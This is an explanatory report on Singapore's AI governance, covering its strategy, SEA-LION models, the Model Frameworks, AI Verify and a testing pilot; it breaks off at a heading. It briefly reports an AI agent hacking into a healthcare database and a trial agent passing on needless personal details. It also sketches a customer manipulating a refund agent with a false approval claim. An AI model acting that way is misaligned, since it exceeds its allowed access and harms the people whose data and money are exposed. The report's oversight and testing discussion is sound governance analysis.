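# Singapore's AI governance: the Model Frameworks, AI Verify and the Singapore Consensus

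## The national AI strategy, its institutions and the SEA-LION language models

Singapore, a city-state of about six million people, has no general artificial intelligence (AI) law. It governs AI mainly through national strategies, voluntary frameworks and testing tools, backed by older laws and rules for particular sectors, such as banking and health care. It builds few frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day, most of which come from American and Chinese companies. The government tries to gain influence and investment by making Singapore a trusted place to use and test AI. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, explained this approach in September 2026 by saying that people have to trust a technology before they will rely on it regularly (AsiaOne, 2026, *Public good is Singapore's 'North Star' for its AI vision*).

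Generative AI and AI agents come up throughout Singapore's policy. Generative AI produces text, images, sound or code in answer to a request. AI agents plan and take actions over several steps, with little human direction. Generative AI came into wide use between the first and second versions of the national strategy, and agents between the second and third.

### Three versions of the strategy

The first National AI Strategy (NAIS), released in November 2019, centred on five national projects: planning freight movements, running municipal services, predicting and managing chronic disease, adapting school lessons to each pupil, and clearing travellers at the border. Each applied AI to one field in which public agencies were already heavily involved.

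Lawrence Wong, then deputy prime minister, launched NAIS 2.0 in December 2023, according to the government's Economic Development Board (EDB). ChatGPT had been released a year earlier. The government shifted the focus of its plan from projects to ten "enablers", the conditions that all AI work needs, such as computing power, data and skilled people. It reasoned that a handful of projects could prove AI useful in a few places but would not supply the engineers that other hospitals and factories lacked. The aim also became more international: "AI for the Public Good, for Singapore and the World". One of the firmer targets was to triple the number of AI practitioners, people with technical skills such as machine learning, to 15,000 over five years.

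Teo announced the third version, an update to NAIS 2.0, on 20 May 2026. It keeps the ten enablers, renames one and gives each a new priority. The government updated the strategy because AI had become cheaper and more capable, and because the benefits were spreading unevenly. Between 2023 and 2024 the share of small and medium-sized firms using AI rose from 4.2% to 14.5%, while among larger firms it rose from 44.0% to 62.5%. Most users were still experimenting. Much of the update is therefore about adoption, and officials plan to help 10,000 smaller firms and 100,000 workers over three years.

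| Enabler | Aim in NAIS 2.0 (2023) | Priority in the 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | AI centres of excellence in companies and sectors | Four sector Missions, and wider adoption by ordinary firms |
| Government | A more productive public service | AI as a routine part of public work |
| Research | Leadership in selected areas | Basic research, applied research and a supply of researchers |
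| Talent | Leading researchers and AI practitioners | Also "AI bilingual" people: experts in another field who can apply AI |
| Capabilities | Better skills in firms and the workforce | AI literacy at every age, and redesigned jobs |
| Ecosystem Integration (formerly Placemaking) | A physical meeting place for the AI community | Joint work across institutions and borders, and an AI park |
| Compute | Much more high-performance computing | Enough computing within sustainability goals, and more efficient AI |
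| Data | More datasets | The right datasets for the Missions, with safeguards |
| Trusted Environment | Safe, reliable systems and updated rules | More testing and sector rules, and a study of whether an AI law is needed |
| Leader in Thought and Action | A voice in international discussion | A hub where rival countries can still exchange ideas |

The four national AI Missions cover advanced manufacturing, financial services, connectivity (air, sea and land transport) and healthcare, which together made up around 40% of the economy in 2025. In each sector, the government plans to publish problems specific enough to draw leading AI companies to Singapore to solve them. This partly returns to the 2019 approach of choosing fields and setting tasks, but on a far larger scale and with private firms at the centre. The government described its hopes for each sector, such as denser air traffic or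 better diagnosis, but set no numerical targets, so it will be hard to tell when a Mission has succeeded.

The government has committed over S$1 billion to public AI research and the training of researchers from 2025 to 2030. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (2026) describes the National AI Council, which the government set up in February 2026 to give the national effort strategic direction. Wong, now prime minister, chairs the council.

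### Who does what

Below the council, Teo's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) sets AI policy. Its agency the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) writes the governance frameworks and runs the testing programmes, some through the AI Verify Foundation, which brings in companies from around the world. IMDA both promotes and regulates the digital industry, which helps explain why its AI guidance tends to read as help for businesses. The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) enforces the data protection law and co-wrote the first Model AI Governance Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that use AI.

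The Government Technology Agency (GovTech) builds digital systems for the rest of the government, including a tool that helps the police find and block scam websites. AI Singapore, the national AI research programme, is based at the National University of Singapore. CNA's *NTU provost Christian Wolfrum appointed to lead Singapore's national AI programme* (2026) reported its change of leadership in July 2026. The Singapore AI Safety Institute, at Nanyang Technological University, researches AI safety. Sector regulators such as the Monetary Authority of Singapore write AI guidance for the firms they supervise, but none of the bodies named here is a general AI regulator.

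The state is also a heavy user of AI. Pair, an AI assistant made for the public service, has reached over 80% of public officers, and more than 73,000 use it every month, according to the Government of Singapore. Officers have built over 7,700 customised versions of it for their own agencies' work. These figures do not measure time saved or errors made.

### SEA-LION

The best example of what the state builds itself is SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network), a family of language models from AI Singapore. A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from very large amounts of text. Most of that text is in English and a few other widely used languages, while Southeast Asia has more than a thousand spoken ones. The gap shows up in tests. Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-LION*, found that popular open models did acceptably on tests derived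 from English material and worse on tests made for the region. On one set of language tasks, an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 51.50 in Indonesian and 15.40 in Tamil, an official language of Singapore. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a rough measure of its size.)

AI Singapore trained its first models from scratch and released them in 2023, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. It then began to build on models that foreign companies had released openly. For version 3, Ng and colleagues took Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2 and trained them further on 200 billion tokens, of which 55% were in the languages of the region, 25% in English and 20% computer code. They included the English partly to keep the models from losing existing abilities. The team then trained the models on about 16.8 million pairs of instructions and answers, five million of which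 were generated by Gemma and Qwen, a model from China's Alibaba. Lastly, the team merged several related models by combining their parameters.

The Gemma version's average score across Indonesian, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese on SEA-HELM, a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, rose from 55.33 to 69.35, and the Llama version's rose from 41.48 to 61.84. The extra training on regional text added 6 to 7 points over the original base models, and each of the two rounds of instruction training that followed added more.

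Version 4 used Gemma and Qwen (Nguyen, Qorib and Ng, *OpenSeal*, 2026). By September 2026 AI Singapore had moved on to Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models, and its *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes the method in detail. Engineers first trained the larger model, which has 120 billion parameters, on a further 33.5 billion tokens. This took less than eight days on 32 Nvidia chips, which largely explains why a small country would start from someone else's model.

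In the next stage the model, called the student, generated its own answers, and a much larger Nvidia model, the teacher, scored them token by token. If p(v) is the probability the student assigns to a possible next token v, and q(v) is the teacher's, training reduces the sum over all v of p(v) × log(p(v)/q(v)). This sum, the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when the two models assign the same probabilities. In practice the engineers used only the tokens the teacher rated most likely. Because the student generates the answers, training corrects mistakes it actually makes. The engineers also mixed in ordinary instruction examples, and at the end merged the result with one of Nvidia's finished models.

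SEA-HELM scores from September 2026 compare the results with Nvidia's models of the same size:

| Language | Nemotron 3 Nano (30B) | SEA-LION v4.8 (30B) | Nemotron 3 Super (120B) | SEA-LION v4.8 (120B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 3.23 | 10.61 | 4.98 | 31.35 |
| Filipino | 55.53 | 61.82 | 66.92 | 71.01 |
| Indonesian | 65.36 | 65.87 | 70.78 | 73.10 |
| Malay | 58.00 | 62.09 | 68.66 | 73.25 |
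| Tamil | 22.50 | 33.14 | 21.83 | 56.35 |
| Thai | 62.90 | 62.60 | 56.61 | 68.66 |
| Vietnamese | 60.72 | 64.86 | 55.31 | 70.36 |
| Average | 46.89 | 51.57 | 49.30 | 63.44 |

The gains are largest in Burmese and Tamil, where Nvidia's models were weakest, and small in Indonesian. On the benchmark's test of recognising unsafe requests and answers, the larger model's score rose from 0 to 65.55 in Tamil but fell from 55.19 to 49.32 in Indonesian. All these numbers warrant some caution because AI Singapore's own researchers helped to build SEA-HELM, although native speakers took part at every stage and the scores average eight runs per model. The comparison is with Nvidia's models only, so it measures what the adaptation added but not how SEA-LION would do against the leading commercial systems. The benchmark has also changed since version 3, so the difference between 63.44 and 69.35 is not evidence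 of a decline.

The Government of Singapore counts over 60 deployments of SEA-LION in healthcare, education, finance and the public sector, though such a count can include small pilots as well as large services. The best-known adopter is the Indonesian technology group GoTo, which built its Sahabat-AI model on SEA-LION. A sister project, MERaLiON, handles speech, including local accents and dialects. The Agency for Science, Technology and Research developed it with a consortium of companies and public bodies, and it is used in elderly care and to protect people against scam calls.

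SEA-LION gives Singapore control over how its models are used and adapted, but falls well short of independence from foreign developers, so whether it counts as "sovereign" depends on how the word is defined. AI Singapore chooses the training data and the tests, and can run the models on machines it controls. Nobody can take back an open model that others have already downloaded. AI Singapore has also moved between Meta, Google, Alibaba and Nvidia, so the project does not depend on any one supplier. But the models' underlying knowledge comes from abroad, as did the teacher model used in training version 4.8 and its tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. This tokenizer, from Nvidia, needs about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as the previous SEA-LION one, and *SEA-LION-v4.8* treats this as a limit that more training data may not overcome. If foreign companies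 stopped releasing open models, Singapore could keep adapting the ones it has, but it would have no comparable foundation for the next generation.

### Land, power and chips

Land, electricity and climate commitments limit how much computing Singapore can host. The government rations new data-centre capacity through a Call-for-Application, and operators compete on strategic, economic, technical and sustainability grounds. A second round was under way in May 2026, and the government also planned a Digital Infrastructure Act to raise minimum sustainability standards. The state's own research computing is modest. Its ASPIRE 2A+ supercomputer has 320 Nvidia H100 chips, and a successor is due from 2026. Private companies account for most of the expansion. Amazon's cloud business plans to invest S$23.5 billion in its Singapore operations by 2028.

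Most of the Nvidia chips billed to companies in Singapore are delivered elsewhere. Stock Analysis' *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)* lists US$23.68 billion of Nvidia's revenue under Singapore for the year to January 2025, about 18% of the total. But in February 2025 a trade minister, Tan See Leng, told Parliament that goods physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). Nvidia's newer accounts, reproduced in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, sort revenue by the location of customers' headquarters, which also does not show where the chips end up.

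This trade puts Singapore's reputation for trust at risk, because the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The Ministry of Home Affairs restated that Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but acts when companies use fraud to evade them (*Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd*, 2026). By 13 November 2026 prosecutors had charged five people and six companies. The central allegation is that executives of the Aperia group told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers (Chua, *Nvidia chips case*, 2026). Preliminary investigations found that servers went on to Malaysia.

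A separate investigation of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, has produced no charges against it. On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed and six related firms on its Entity List, which means they need export licences that the department will probably refuse. Megaspeed had said a week earlier that it complies with US controls (AsiaOne, 2026, *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*). On 24 November the prime minister said that Singapore was still investigating and was working out a way for the United States to do its own enforcement (Wong Pei Ting, 2026, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). He added that Singapore had not received all the information it had requested from the Americans.

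## The Model AI Governance Frameworks and the law behind them

The three Model Frameworks cover traditional AI, generative AI and AI agents. They are voluntary, but laws on personal data, fraud, elections and employment apply whether or not a company uses AI. Following a framework does not excuse breaking those laws.

### Traditional AI

PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) is the second edition, published a year after the first came out in January 2019. It is for organisations that use AI on a large scale, such as a bank processing loan applications, and not for firms whose office software has gained an AI feature. Its two principles are that organisations should make sure decisions involving AI are explainable, transparent and fair, and that they should put people's interests first, including their safety and well-being. PDPC accepts that perfect fairness or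 explainability is impossible and asks organisations to come as close as they can.

The practical advice covers four areas. An organisation should decide who is responsible for its AI systems and how to control their risks. It should decide how closely a person must be involved in each kind of decision. Its staff should check the data and then test and monitor the models. It should also tell customers and others how it uses AI and give them a way to respond.

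PDPC distinguishes three levels of human involvement. With a human "in the loop", the AI only makes recommendations and a person decides, as when a doctor uses it to suggest diagnoses. With a human "over the loop", the AI acts while a person supervises and can take over. With a human "out of the loop", the AI acts alone. An organisation chooses between them by estimating how likely a wrong decision is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. An online shop can leave food recommendations entirely to AI, since a bad suggestion does the customer little harm. Computer Weekly reported that the Singapore bank DBS used this method for a model for detecting money laundering and chose to keep a human over the loop.

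The method leaves a lot to organisations' judgement. PDPC gives no scale for probability or severity and does not assign a level of human involvement to each combination of the two. Organisations can also consider whether the harm is reversible and whether human involvement is practical. For example, nobody could approve each decision in time in high-speed trading, however large the possible losses.

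### Generative AI

With generative AI, one company often trains the model, another hosts it and a third builds it into a product, so it can be unclear who should prevent harm or pay for it. The AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) divides the work into nine "dimensions", which fall to different groups:

| Who must act | Dimension | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
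| Developers, deployers and cloud providers | Accountability | Agree in advance who handles which risks |
| Developers and deployers | Trusted Development and Deployment | Follow basic safety practices, evaluate systems and publish key facts about them, like a food label |
| Developers and deployers | Incident Reporting | Let outsiders report weaknesses, and notify those affected when something goes wrong |
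| Developers and deployers | Security | Protect systems at every stage, including against attacks on the model itself |
| Outside testers and standards bodies | Testing and Assurance | Develop common tests and a way to accredit testers |
| Developers, publishers and platforms | Content Provenance | Show where content came from and whether AI made or changed it |
| Governments and developers | Data | Clarify how privacy and copyright law apply, and improve the quality of data |
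| Governments and researchers | Safety and Alignment R&D | Study how to keep models in line with human intentions, and share the work across borders |
| Governments and industry | AI for Public Good | Widen access, train workers and limit environmental costs |

The Foundation borrows its approach to accountability from cloud computing, where providers and their customers set out which of them secures what. It says the party with the most control over a risk should deal with it. For harms that nobody foresaw, it suggests more flexible liability laws and further study of no-fault insurance, which pays victims without first settling who was to blame. The Foundation leaves some important thresholds for later, including how serious an incident must be before a company formally reports it.

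IMDA has since developed the food-label idea for chatbots. Its *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots*, released in July 2026, recommend that companies offering chatbots to the public publish an "info card" for each one. The card should include at least one concrete statement on each of four topics: what the chatbot can do, how reliable and safe it is, what happens to users' data and how to report a problem. A warning to check answers before making important decisions counts as concrete, but "We take safety seriously" does not. The guidelines are voluntary and do not cover chatbots used only by a company's own staff.

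### AI agents

Teo launched the agent framework in Davos on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) called it the first comprehensive guide of its kind in the world. After feedback from more than 60 companies, IMDA revised it in May to cover risks that arise when several agents interact and ways to check that human reviewers are paying attention. The revised version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), gives four-part advice to organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them.

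To limit risk in advance, an organisation should first decide whether a task suits an agent, based on how likely an error is and how much damage it could do. It should then give the agent only the tools and data it needs, its own traceable identity, and no more authority than the person it acts for. IMDA prefers limits built into the software to written instructions, which an agent may misread or an attacker may get around. The software company Dayos, for example, sorts its internal IT requests by risk. An agent handles 60% of them, such as password resets, without an engineer. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

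**Human accountability.** Managers should divide responsibility among their own teams and set their suppliers' obligations by contract. A person should approve high-stakes or irreversible actions. Reviewers may show automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has usually been right, so IMDA suggests tracking how often they reject an agent's proposals and how quickly they answer. Very few rejections or very fast answers may mean they have stopped checking.

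**Technical controls.** Organisations should test an agent's whole sequence of actions, not just its final answer, repeat the tests because its behaviour varies, and release it gradually. In a trial by Google and Singapore government agencies, an agent that filled in applications for social assistance often included unnecessary personal details. Its recorded reasoning showed that it sometimes assumed it had to pass on everything it had received. A test that checked only whether the agent completed the form could have missed these disclosures.

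**User responsibility.** Customers should know that they are dealing with an agent, what it is allowed to do and which person to contact if it goes wrong. Employees who work with agents also need training, partly so that they can still do the job themselves when an agent fails.

### An example: an agent that issues refunds

Take an imaginary online shop whose customer-service agent can issue refunds. The shop and the figures are invented, but the safeguards follow IMDA's recommendations.

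The agent can read the refund policy and the orders of the customer it is talking to. It cannot see other customers' orders or full card numbers. It can change only the status of a refund, and the money can go only to the card used for the order, up to the original price. The shop builds these limits into its payment system. A customer who writes that a manager has already approved S$900 for a S$60 kettle might fool the agent, but the payment system would still block the refund.

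| Refund | What happens |
|---|---|
| Up to S$50 | The agent pays |
| S$50.01 to S$500 | An employee approves or rejects it after reading a short summary |
| Over S$500 | A supervisor decides and writes down the reason |
| Any amount, but unusual (a third claim in a month, say) | An employee decides |
| Approval needed, but nobody available | The money stays where it is |

The first row is debatable. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need approval, which, read strictly, would require a person to check every refund. But it also describes arrangements in which an agent needs approval only for payments above a set amount. The shop chooses this because it can afford to lose S$50. However, an agent could make a thousand wrong S$50 refunds overnight, costing S$50,000, so the shop also limits the total the agent can pay in a day.

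For each refund, the shop records the customer's request, the data the agent read, the agent's reasoning, the amount and the agent's version. If an employee approved the payment, the shop also records who they were and how long they took. Nobody can delete these records. IMDA warns that the reasoning a model writes down may not be the real reason for what it did, so the record of its actions is better evidence.

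If the delivery company rewords its tracking messages and the agent starts refunding parcels that have arrived, the shop bears the loss and is accountable to its customers. Within the shop, the product team is responsible for not testing the agent after the change, and the managers who set the agent's limits are responsible for those limits. Employees are responsible only for refunds they approved. If the shop bought the agent from a supplier, their contract determines whether the supplier pays anything. The framework gives nobody a right to compensation, so a customer whom the agent wrongly refused would have to rely on ordinary contract and consumer law.

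### What the law requires

The Personal Data Protection Act 2012 is the law that affects the widest range of companies using AI. On 20 July, PDPC (2026) issued guidelines on how the Act applies to generative AI. They are advisory, but they interpret binding duties, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) explains. A company that needs consent to train a model on its customers' data on a large scale must tell them about the AI training and explain which data it will use and how, and what the model does. A notice about "new product development" is not enough. The company also may not require customers to consent, as a condition of service, to uses of their data beyond what is reasonable to provide that service. However, a company needs consent only if no exception applies, and the exceptions include research and business improvement.

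Other laws deal with particular harms. The Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act, passed in 2024, bans realistic online content that uses digital manipulation to show candidates saying or doing things they did not. The ban applies during election periods. Police can use the Online Criminal Harms Act to disrupt scams, including those that use AI. The Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act, passed in November 2025, provides for an Online Safety Commission that can order the removal of harmful content, such as intimate images posted without consent, and gives victims new grounds to sue. In a February 2026 reply to Cai Yinzhou, MDDI still described that Act as upcoming. These laws mostly concern what people do with AI and what they post online. They would be little help with the refund agent, because they do not set out how a company should test or supervise one.

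Finance has gone further than most sectors. The Monetary Authority of Singapore published its principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, known as FEAT, in November 2018, two months before the first Model Framework. Through the Veritas consortium, which began in 2019, the authority worked with banks and technology companies to turn the principles into assessment methods, such as checks on whether a credit-scoring model treats groups of customers fairly. Project MindForge later studied the risks of generative AI in finance. In November 2025 the authority proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions. Under the draft, boards and senior managers would oversee AI risks, and firms would keep an inventory of their AI systems and apply stricter controls to the more important ones.

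The Monetary Authority has since rolled out the guidelines, which began as a draft, and plans to consult the industry in 2027 on further guidance for agents, according to *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; safeguards under review* (Tan, 2026). Such guidelines do not have the force of law, but the authority can consider a firm's compliance when assessing its risks. A bank therefore has a stronger reason to follow them than the online shop has to follow IMDA's framework.

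### The argument over voluntary rules

The government's main argument is that existing laws already cover many of the harms AI can cause. For example, an employer that uses AI to choose staff will still have to meet the fair-hiring requirements of the upcoming Workplace Fairness Act. The government also uses guidelines to learn what works before it makes rules. In a July 2026 reply to Alex Yeo, MDDI said that sector guidelines may not require compliance at first but give regulators useful feedback for later policy.

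The agent framework supports this argument to some extent, since IMDA revised it within four months. But the feedback came from companies that chose to take part, so it reveals little about the companies a law would be meant for, which are those that ignore the guidance.

Members of Parliament from both the governing party and the opposition have pressed the ministry on this:

- **Andre Low**, of the opposition Workers' Party, asked whether the government would seek legal powers over what agents do and the content AI generates. MDDI's reply of October 2025 listed existing laws and promised a review of the frameworks, but did not say whether it would seek new powers.
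- **Cai Yinzhou** asked how the ministry would audit AI models against the Model Framework. It pointed to its guidelines and to AI Verify, and described no audits.
- **Sylvia Lim**, who chairs the Workers' Party, asked how people could hold anyone accountable for an agent if no rule required companies to disclose that they were using one, and what would trigger binding rules. In MDDI's reply of May 2026, the ministry said that the framework already encourages companies to tell users. It named no trigger.
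- **Alex Yeo** asked what level of risk would justify regulation, and whether the ministry would require human oversight of automated decisions such as hiring. It gave three considerations: how a company uses the technology, what harm may result and whether existing measures work. It set no threshold and did not answer the question about oversight.
- **Cassandra Lee** asked whether disclosure would become compulsory for chatbots in sensitive areas such as healthcare. MDDI's reply of September 2026 referred to the same three considerations.

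These considerations are sensible, but a company could not use them to predict whether its product will be regulated. The European Union avoids this problem by classifying certain uses as high-risk by law, including tools that sort job applications. From late 2027 such systems will need activity logs and a high level of accuracy, according to *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* (Chee, 2026). The ministry's best reply is probably the one it gave to Cai, that testing standards are still developing, because a law that requires accuracy is hard to enforce if nobody agrees on how to measure it.

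Teo has moved some way towards regulation. She had earlier said that the government had no immediate plan for an overarching AI law. In the strategy update of May 2026, the government then promised to assess whether Singapore needs one. On 17 September she said that AI would in time need arrangements like those in civil aviation, where thousands of standards and regulations keep passengers safe (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). Many aviation rules are compulsory, so the comparison suggests binding rules at some point. But the Singapore measures she cited were AI Verify, the AI Safety Institute and the Model Frameworks, none of which compels companies to do anything.

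In October she went further and called AI companies' existing safeguards insufficient. One reason, according to CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable* (2026), is that malicious users can get around them by switching to openly available models. A few days later she said the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). MPs had raised the matter after an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian healthcare database. No Singapore agency had reported an attack by an unsupervised agent.

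It is unclear how much has changed in practice. On 7 October Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, told Parliament that existing rules applied to agents and that the government was "reviewing how to adapt and strengthen these frameworks". The ministry had given Andre Low almost word for word the same answer a year earlier, before the agent framework existed. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reported that another senior minister of state, Jasmin Lau, said on 4 November that the government was working with industry, regulators and international partners on safeguards and standards for agents. The government has not said whether any of these will be binding, or when it will finish assessing the need for a law.

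## AI Verify and the testing of real applications

Companies that want to show they follow the principles in the Model Frameworks can use AI Verify, a testing framework with an open-source software toolkit. IMDA and PDPC launched it as a pilot in May 2022 and released the code a year later. A company tests its own system on its own computers and decides who sees the results. There is no pass mark. The Ministry of Communications and Information's *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022) states that AI Verify sets no ethical standards and does not guarantee that a tested system is safe or free from bias. The ministry, since renamed MDDI, chose self-testing so that companies could protect their commercial interests and still report results on a common basis. It hoped to use the companies' experience to build benchmarks for each industry.

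### How AI Verify works

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* has a checklist for each of eleven principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human oversight, and the well-being of society and the environment. Each item lists an outcome, a process for reaching it and the evidence a company should have. Under one transparency item, for example, a company should tell customers that a product uses AI and keep a copy of the message. The company answers "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and can add an explanation. An outside auditor can go through the same checklist, but companies don't have to hire one.

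Technical tests cover three of the principles: explainability, robustness and fairness. The AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* describes the tests as black-box, meaning the toolkit examines a model's inputs and outputs, not its internal workings.

The explainability test estimates how much each input, such as an applicant's income, affects the model's predictions. One method uses Shapley values, a game theory technique for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In principle, the software adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the prediction, and averages that change over every possible order. The robustness test measures the model's accuracy on ordinary test data and then on data altered to provoke mistakes, such as blurred pictures for an image model. The fairness test compares how often the model is right or wrong about different groups of people.

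The toolkit then puts the checklist answers and test results into a report. The AI Verify Foundation's sample, *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023), covers a made-up credit-risk model from "ABC Company". The company answered "Yes" to 32 of 85 checks, "No" to 29 and "Not Applicable" to 24. The model was right 50% of the time, the same as a coin toss, and only 26% of the time on the altered data. The summary page lists three out of three technical tests as successfully run, but this means only that the software finished them. The report later warns that the model may not be robust and suggests improvements. Where safeguards are missing, it advises the company to consider whether it can accept the risk.

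Companies can also design their own reports and choose which tests and checks to include, according to another guide from the AI Verify Foundation. If a report has no fairness result, readers therefore cannot tell whether the company skipped the test or ran it and left out a poor result.

The original toolkit could test models that sort cases into categories or predict a number from tables or images, which suits a loan model but not a chatbot. An update in May 2025 extended the framework to generative AI and added checks such as whether users can tell they are dealing with an AI system. The AI Verify Foundation now lists 106 checks on its website, 17 of them on safety. AI agents remain a gap. When Cai Yinzhou asked in August 2026 whether AI Verify was being extended to them, MDDI (2026) referred to the agent framework and did not mention AI Verify.

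### An example: a loan model

Suppose a bank uses a model to approve or reject loan applications from two groups, A and B. The model wrongly rejects 10% of the creditworthy applicants in group A and 18% of those in group B. These figures are invented.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Of these, rejected | 100 | 180 | |
| Applicants who would not repay | 200 | 360 | |
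| Of these, rejected | 150 | 270 | |
| Share of creditworthy applicants rejected (false negative rate) | 10% | 18% | 8 points |
| Share of rejected applicants who would have repaid (false omission rate) | 40% | 40% | 0 |

If the bank tests for parity in the false negative rate, the toolkit subtracts one group's rate from the other's and reports a gap of 0.08, where zero is ideal. If the bank picks the false omission rate instead, the toolkit reports no gap. Both measures count the creditworthy applicants whom the bank rejected. The first divides that count by the number of creditworthy applicants and the second by the number of rejected ones, and group B has more rejected applicants.

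The bank decides which measure to use. More than 20 fairness measures exist, and no model can satisfy them all, according to a guide from the AI Verify Foundation. The guide helps companies choose with three questions: what they consider fair, whose treatment concerns them most, and whether the final decision depends heavily on the model. The answer to the last question determines which total to divide by. By the guide's logic, a bank whose staff make the final decision would use the false negative rate and find the gap of 8 points, while a bank that leaves the decision to the model would use the false omission rate and find no gap, even though its applicants are more exposed to the model's mistakes.

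The bank also decides how large a gap it will accept. If it considers 8 points negligible, the report recommends no further action. Otherwise, the report suggests looking for bias in the data, reviewing the model's parameters or correcting its outputs. A customer or regulator who received the report would see the 8-point gap but no standard to compare it with.

The test is also difficult to apply in practice because a bank has to estimate some of the numbers it needs. It rarely learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid a loan.

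### The AI Verify Foundation and Project Moonshot

The AI Verify Foundation, which maintains the toolkit, is a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA. IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)* says that seven "premier members" set the foundation's direction: IMDA itself, Aicadium, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat and Salesforce. By 2025 the foundation had about 200 member organisations. Its membership brings in expertise that a small agency would struggle to hire, but also lets companies that sell AI help decide how the tools for testing it develop.

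For generative AI the Foundation offers Project Moonshot, another open-source toolkit. It combines benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a method for scoring the answers, with automated red-teaming, in which software tries to provoke harmful or unintended answers. The Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* describes a test for whether an application discloses confidential data. The user connects the application, picks the test and chooses how many prompts to send. A second language model, here OpenAI's GPT-4o, judges the answers, and Moonshot turns the score into a grade from A to E. The grade looks more like a verdict than anything in the original toolkit, but under the testing framework the company's own product managers and risk staff still decide whether a score is good enough for the intended use.

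### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

In February 2025 IMDA and the Foundation began a pilot in which 16 specialist firms tested generative AI applications from 17 other organisations. About half of the 33 participants were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other places, including Germany, Taiwan and the United States. The applications included an email writer for Standard Chartered's wealth managers, a chatbot for passengers at Changi Airport and a service that checks suspected scams. Sixteen of the 17 applications were already in use, seven of them in trial versions or with a limited group of users. In 12 of the applications, a person was involved in every case.

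The testers examined whole applications instead of the language models inside them. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* gives two reasons. A hospital can tolerate far fewer invented facts than a staff helpdesk can, so a model's general safety score is a poor guide to whether it suits either job. An application also connects the model to databases and other software, any of which can fail.

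Most organisations wanted to know whether their application was accurate and robust, whether it followed the rules of their industry, and whether it produced unsafe content. Ready-made benchmarks were of little use except in testing for unsafe content, so testers mostly built their own test data. They relied mainly on human reviewers and other language models to mark the answers. A model can mark thousands of answers quickly, but it makes mistakes, so people have to check its marking against their own.

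The best-documented case is Changi General Hospital's tool for summarising reports on colonoscopies and the tissue samples taken during them. It runs on Pair, the public service's AI assistant, and uses a version of Anthropic's Claude. The tool picks out eight facts, such as the number and size of any polyps, and applies American medical guidelines to recommend follow-up. The hospital hoped to eventually use it widely without a person checking every summary.

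SoftServe, a consulting company, tested the tool on about 100 anonymised reports for which medical experts had already recorded the correct answers. It checked the eight facts and the final recommendation separately. It also wrote the guidelines as ordinary code to check whether each recommendation followed from the facts. Finally, it looked for contradictions, such as a size given for a growth that the summary said was absent. The work took around 30 hours of staff time, and running the language model cost very little.

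The accuracy figures are confidential, but the AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) discloses that the tool sometimes gave the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong, which can happen because different findings may lead to the same advice. The same error could lead to the wrong recommendation for another patient. The test was also flawed because SoftServe's code left out some unusual cases.

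A hundred reports are also too few for a clinical tool. Even if the tool had made no mistakes on them, its true error rate could have been as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. A perfect score on 1,000 reports, the number the case study suggests for a future test, would lower that limit to about 0.3%. But a test that size would be harder to run, because the hospital's busy experts would have to label every report.

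The Foundation drew four lessons from the 17 cases. Companies should decide which risks matter in their setting before they test, expect to create their own test data, check the steps inside an application as well as its final output, and be careful when using language models as judges. The Foundation also found that human experts were essential at every stage, from choosing the tests to interpreting the results. "The technology is not good enough for us to blindly trust," one of the organisers told The Straits Times. At Changi General Hospital, for example, the test of a tool intended to reduce human checking ended with a recommendation to keep a medical expert involved.

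These lessons are plausible, and most would be useful to any company starting to test. But they come from organisations that volunteered, and a company with a badly built application has little reason to volunteer. Three of the 17 deployers did not let the Foundation name them. Because the Foundation published methods and lessons instead of scores, outsiders cannot tell how many of the applications had serious faults, or whether their owners fixed them.

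### From the pilot to a standard

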